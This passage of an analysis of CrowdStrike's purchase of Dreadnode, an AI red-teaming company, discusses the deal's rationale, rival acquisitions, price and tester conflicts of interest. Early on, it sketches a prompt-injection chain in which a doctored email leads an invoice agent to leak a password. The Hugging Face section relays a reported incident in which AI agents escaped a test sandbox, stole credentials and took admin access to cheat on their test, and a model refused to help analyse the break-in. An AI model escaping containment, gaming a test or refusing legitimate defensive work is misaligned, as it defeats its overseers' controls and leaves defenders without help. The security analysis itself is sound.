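The clearest overlap is with the older half of Dreadnode's business. Strikes, Worlds and Ares are all for agents that attack ordinary networks. CrowdStrike has little reason to sell them next to Adversary Emulation, but they could be valuable to the lab for training and measuring Red Tempest. This would also explain why Dreadnode's team is joining the lab.

A combined test could find attack routes that neither product would find alone. Suppose a doctored email gets the invoice agent to open a shared folder and copy an old password into its reply, and the attacker then uses that password to enter the payroll server. Dreadnode's software could find the first half and Adversary Emulation the second, but each finding might look minor in a separate report, since the leak seems less urgent if nobody has checked what the password opens. CrowdStrike hasn't announced a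 combined test, but offering one would be a better reason to own both products than having a longer list of attacks.

### The argument from Hugging Face

Kurtz's broader argument about AI attackers and defenders relies on an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In Kurtz's account, reported by Alspach (2026) in *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, the agents stole credentials and gained administrator access to several groups of internal servers. He says they were trying to cheat on their test, not to cause damage, and concludes that these limited aims, rather than its own defences, protected Hugging Face.

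Kurtz's main lesson is that the attackers, not the defenders, had the most capable AI. By this account, when Hugging Face asked an AI model to help analyse the break-in, the model refused because its safety training led it to treat the material as dangerous. In Barcelona, Kurtz added that slowing AI development wouldn't help with present risks, since attackers already have capable models.

The refusal is the strongest part of the argument. Defenders need a model that will examine an attack, and Dheekonda described the same problem with a model that refused to build legitimate tests. A company that owns its attacking and defending models can decide what they refuse. CrowdStrike could also run Dreadnode's agent on Red Tempest, so testing wouldn't depend on another developer's rules.

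Other parts of the account support the conclusion less well. Kurtz says that Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity but didn't raise enough alarm to bring in the administrators. A capable defending model might have recognised the pattern, but a simpler rule about whom to alert might also have helped. Kurtz was launching SafeMind in the same speech, so he had an obvious interest in concluding that people should buy it.

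The incident also points to a risk in the work CrowdStrike is buying, because it began with AI agents in a test, and Dreadnode's business involves running attacking agents in test environments. SafeMind repeatedly improves an attacker against a defence. Both Dreadnode's test environments and SafeMind need strict limits on what the attacker can reach, because an agent that is good at finding a way into the payroll server may also find a way out of the test copy. Dreadnode sets some of these limits in its hosted evaluations, but customers who use their own copies must set their own.

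It is less clear that Dreadnode's current product would have prevented anything at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke the rules while pursuing a goal they had been given, not because they were following a stranger's hidden instructions. Dreadnode's tests for rogue agents may miss this kind of behavior.

### CrowdStrike's other purchases

The Dreadnode deal is one of a series through which CrowdStrike has expanded where it can monitor or control AI. Pangea, which it bought in 2025, supplied the guardrails. CrowdStrike says Pangea also lets a business block public AI models while allowing approved internal ones.

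CrowdStrike announced two more acquisitions in January 2026. On 8 January, CrowdStrike (2026) said it would buy SGNL, whose software grants and withdraws access as circumstances change. For example, the software could remove an agent's access to the accounts when the task ends. CrowdStrike (2026) then announced that it would buy Seraphic, which adds security controls to ordinary web browsers, where many employees use AI tools.

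Zscaler would add control over network connections. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, as saying that the company wants to be "the operating system of security". *'Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale'* (Kelly, 2026) reports that analysts think Zscaler may fill the last gap in the platform, though customers still have questions.

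Most of these products act only in response to an event, such as a login, a prompt or a connection. Dreadnode's software creates such events, which makes it useful for checking whether the other purchases work together. For instance, a test could show that Pangea's filter misses a hidden instruction but SGNL's access rules stop the resulting payment.

### What rivals have bought

Several other companies had already bought firms that test AI systems:

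| Buyer | Company bought | Announced | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Scans AI models for malicious code and tests AI applications |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Filters attacks on AI applications and tests for them |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Finds a company's AI systems and attacks them automatically |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications |

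A customer comparing CrowdStrike with Palo Alto Networks in the summer of 2026 would have found that only Palo Alto Networks offered automated AI testing. That gap is a plausible reason for CrowdStrike to buy a finished product instead of spending a year building one, though the company hasn't said this was why.

Lakera is the closest match to Dreadnode. It runs Gandalf, a popular online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Like Dreadnode's Crucible, the game collects a large record of how people attack language models. Check Point got a filter as well as tests when it bought Lakera, while CrowdStrike already had filters from Pangea.

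OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because OpenAI makes the models that many customers want to test. It can use the test results to train those models, which a security company usually can't do with another company's models. But customers who compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's may not want OpenAI to own the testing tool.

The Zscaler deal would also give CrowdStrike SPLX, and with it a second tool that automatically attacks AI systems to test them. CrowdStrike announced that deal only 20 days after the Dreadnode one. A $43.9 billion agreement normally takes longer than that to negotiate, so CrowdStrike probably knew when it agreed to buy Dreadnode that it might soon own both. This is another reason to think it wanted Dreadnode's people and research, not just any testing product.

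CrowdStrike may also have wanted a product sooner than the Zscaler deal could provide one. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal* that the Zscaler deal should close between August 2027 and January 2028, at least six months after Dreadnode's. Kurtz told analysts that SafeMind's models would then learn from network data too. CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have explained what it will do with two AI testing products.

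### The reported price

Dreadnode cost $95 million, less than a quarter of the $400 million reported for Fiddler and much less than the $260 million that NAND Research's *Research Note* gives as the reported price of Pangea. The $14 million that Dreadnode is known to have raised is a poor guide to its value because investors provided it in early 2025, and it doesn't reflect what customers were paying by late 2026.

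One likely reason for the gap with Fiddler is how often customers use each product. Fiddler's software can record every step of every agent, so its work grows with the number of invoices an agent handles, while a customer might run Dreadnode's tests before a release and after each change. Free alternatives probably also limit what Dreadnode can charge for its attacks. Dreadnode may also have had fewer customers, but the companies haven't published the revenue figures needed to check this.

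The price is consistent with CrowdStrike buying a research team that came with a useful product. CrowdStrike could justify it even if the product never sells well, provided the team makes Red Tempest noticeably better. If the main researchers leave, the price will look high for a catalogue that overlaps with free software.

### A tester that also sells the repair

CBINEWS reports that Falcon Guardian will base its recommendations on Dreadnode's findings. CrowdStrike will then find a fault, judge how serious it is and sell one of the possible repairs.

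The most likely problem is that CrowdStrike would recommend a fix that costs more than necessary. Suppose a test shows that the building firm's agent can change suppliers' bank details. The firm could fix this for free by removing that permission. A Guardian rule that watches for suspicious changes would cost money and work less reliably. CrowdStrike could steer the firm towards Guardian without lying, by listing the paid option first or leaving out fixes that its software can't make.

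The way testers count successes can also bias the results. In the Llama Scout study, the success rate was about 85% on a broad count and 60% on a narrow one. A seller who used the broad count before a customer bought a guardrail and the narrow count afterwards could show that same drop even if the guardrail did nothing. There is no evidence that anyone plans to do this, but a customer should insist on the same definition, attacks and judge in both tests.

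CrowdStrike will also be testing its own products. A high attack success rate helps sell Guardian before a sale, but embarrasses the company once Guardian is protecting the agent. The most useful results for customers would show Dreadnode's best attacks getting past Guardian, but CrowdStrike has the least reason to publish those.

There are good arguments on the other side. A combined company can repair the faults it finds faster, and a report protects customers only if someone acts on it. CrowdStrike also has a strong interest in finding real faults, since a theft from a customer that uses Guardian would hurt its reputation. Even as an independent company, Dreadnode had an incentive to report faults, because a tester that never finds any soon loses its customers. A sceptical customer can also have someone else rerun Dreadnode's recorded attacks.

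In an interview about Zscaler, Bernard partly answered worries about dependence on CrowdStrike by saying that other companies could still build tools for the platform and that CrowdStrike wasn't telling customers to use it as their only supplier. This helps a customer who wants another company's guardrail, but CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have said publicly how Dreadnode will evaluate that guardrail.

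American law addresses a similar conflict in accounting by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Security testing has no general rule like this. A customer can get some of the same protection by hiring an outside firm to repeat the most important tests once a year. Free tools offer limited help because their owners have interests too. Microsoft makes PyRIT, OpenAI owns Promptfoo, and Garak comes from NVIDIA, which helped build SafeMind.

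### Open-source tools, research and government work

CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have promised to maintain Dreadnode's open-source tools. People who already have a copy of Rigging or Dyana can normally keep using it under the licence it came with, but CrowdStrike could stop fixing the tools or keep later versions private. Tools for attacking AI models go out of date quickly, so a year without updates could make them much less useful. OpenAI said that Promptfoo's open-source project would continue, and CrowdStrike could easily make a similar commitment.

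Dreadnode's public research may be at greater risk. Its papers named the models they tested and reported costs, failures and doubtful labels, so readers could find mistakes in their headline claims. CrowdStrike's SafeMind announcement had none of this detail. The NVIDIA post shows that CrowdStrike can take part in more open work, including a test with small samples and admitted failures. Whether the lab publishes results for Red Tempest on a test such as AIRTBench, with the competing models named, will be an early sign of CrowdStrike's intentions.

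The lab has some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how to train an attacking model would also help criminals. CrowdStrike plans to restrict access to the separate SafeMind models through Project QuiltWorks, a programme that connects AI models and outside data to its platform. The company could still publish success rates, costs and judging methods without releasing the attacks.

The acquisition could make Dreadnode's work for AI developers awkward. A developer that wants an unreleased model tested has to reveal the model's weaknesses to the tester. Dreadnode used to be an independent specialist, but CrowdStrike sells security models and advertises them as better than the leading general ones. Some developers may accept this under a strict contract, while others may prefer a tester with no competing model.

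Dreadnode's government work is harder to assess because no public contract shows how much of it there is. Any American agencies that use Dreadnode may be comfortable with a large American supplier, but they may care most about the attacking agents, which CrowdStrike has the least reason to sell openly. Customers in other countries may want to know whether methods developed for an intelligence agency, or weaknesses found in their own systems, could pass between Dreadnode's government and commercial work.
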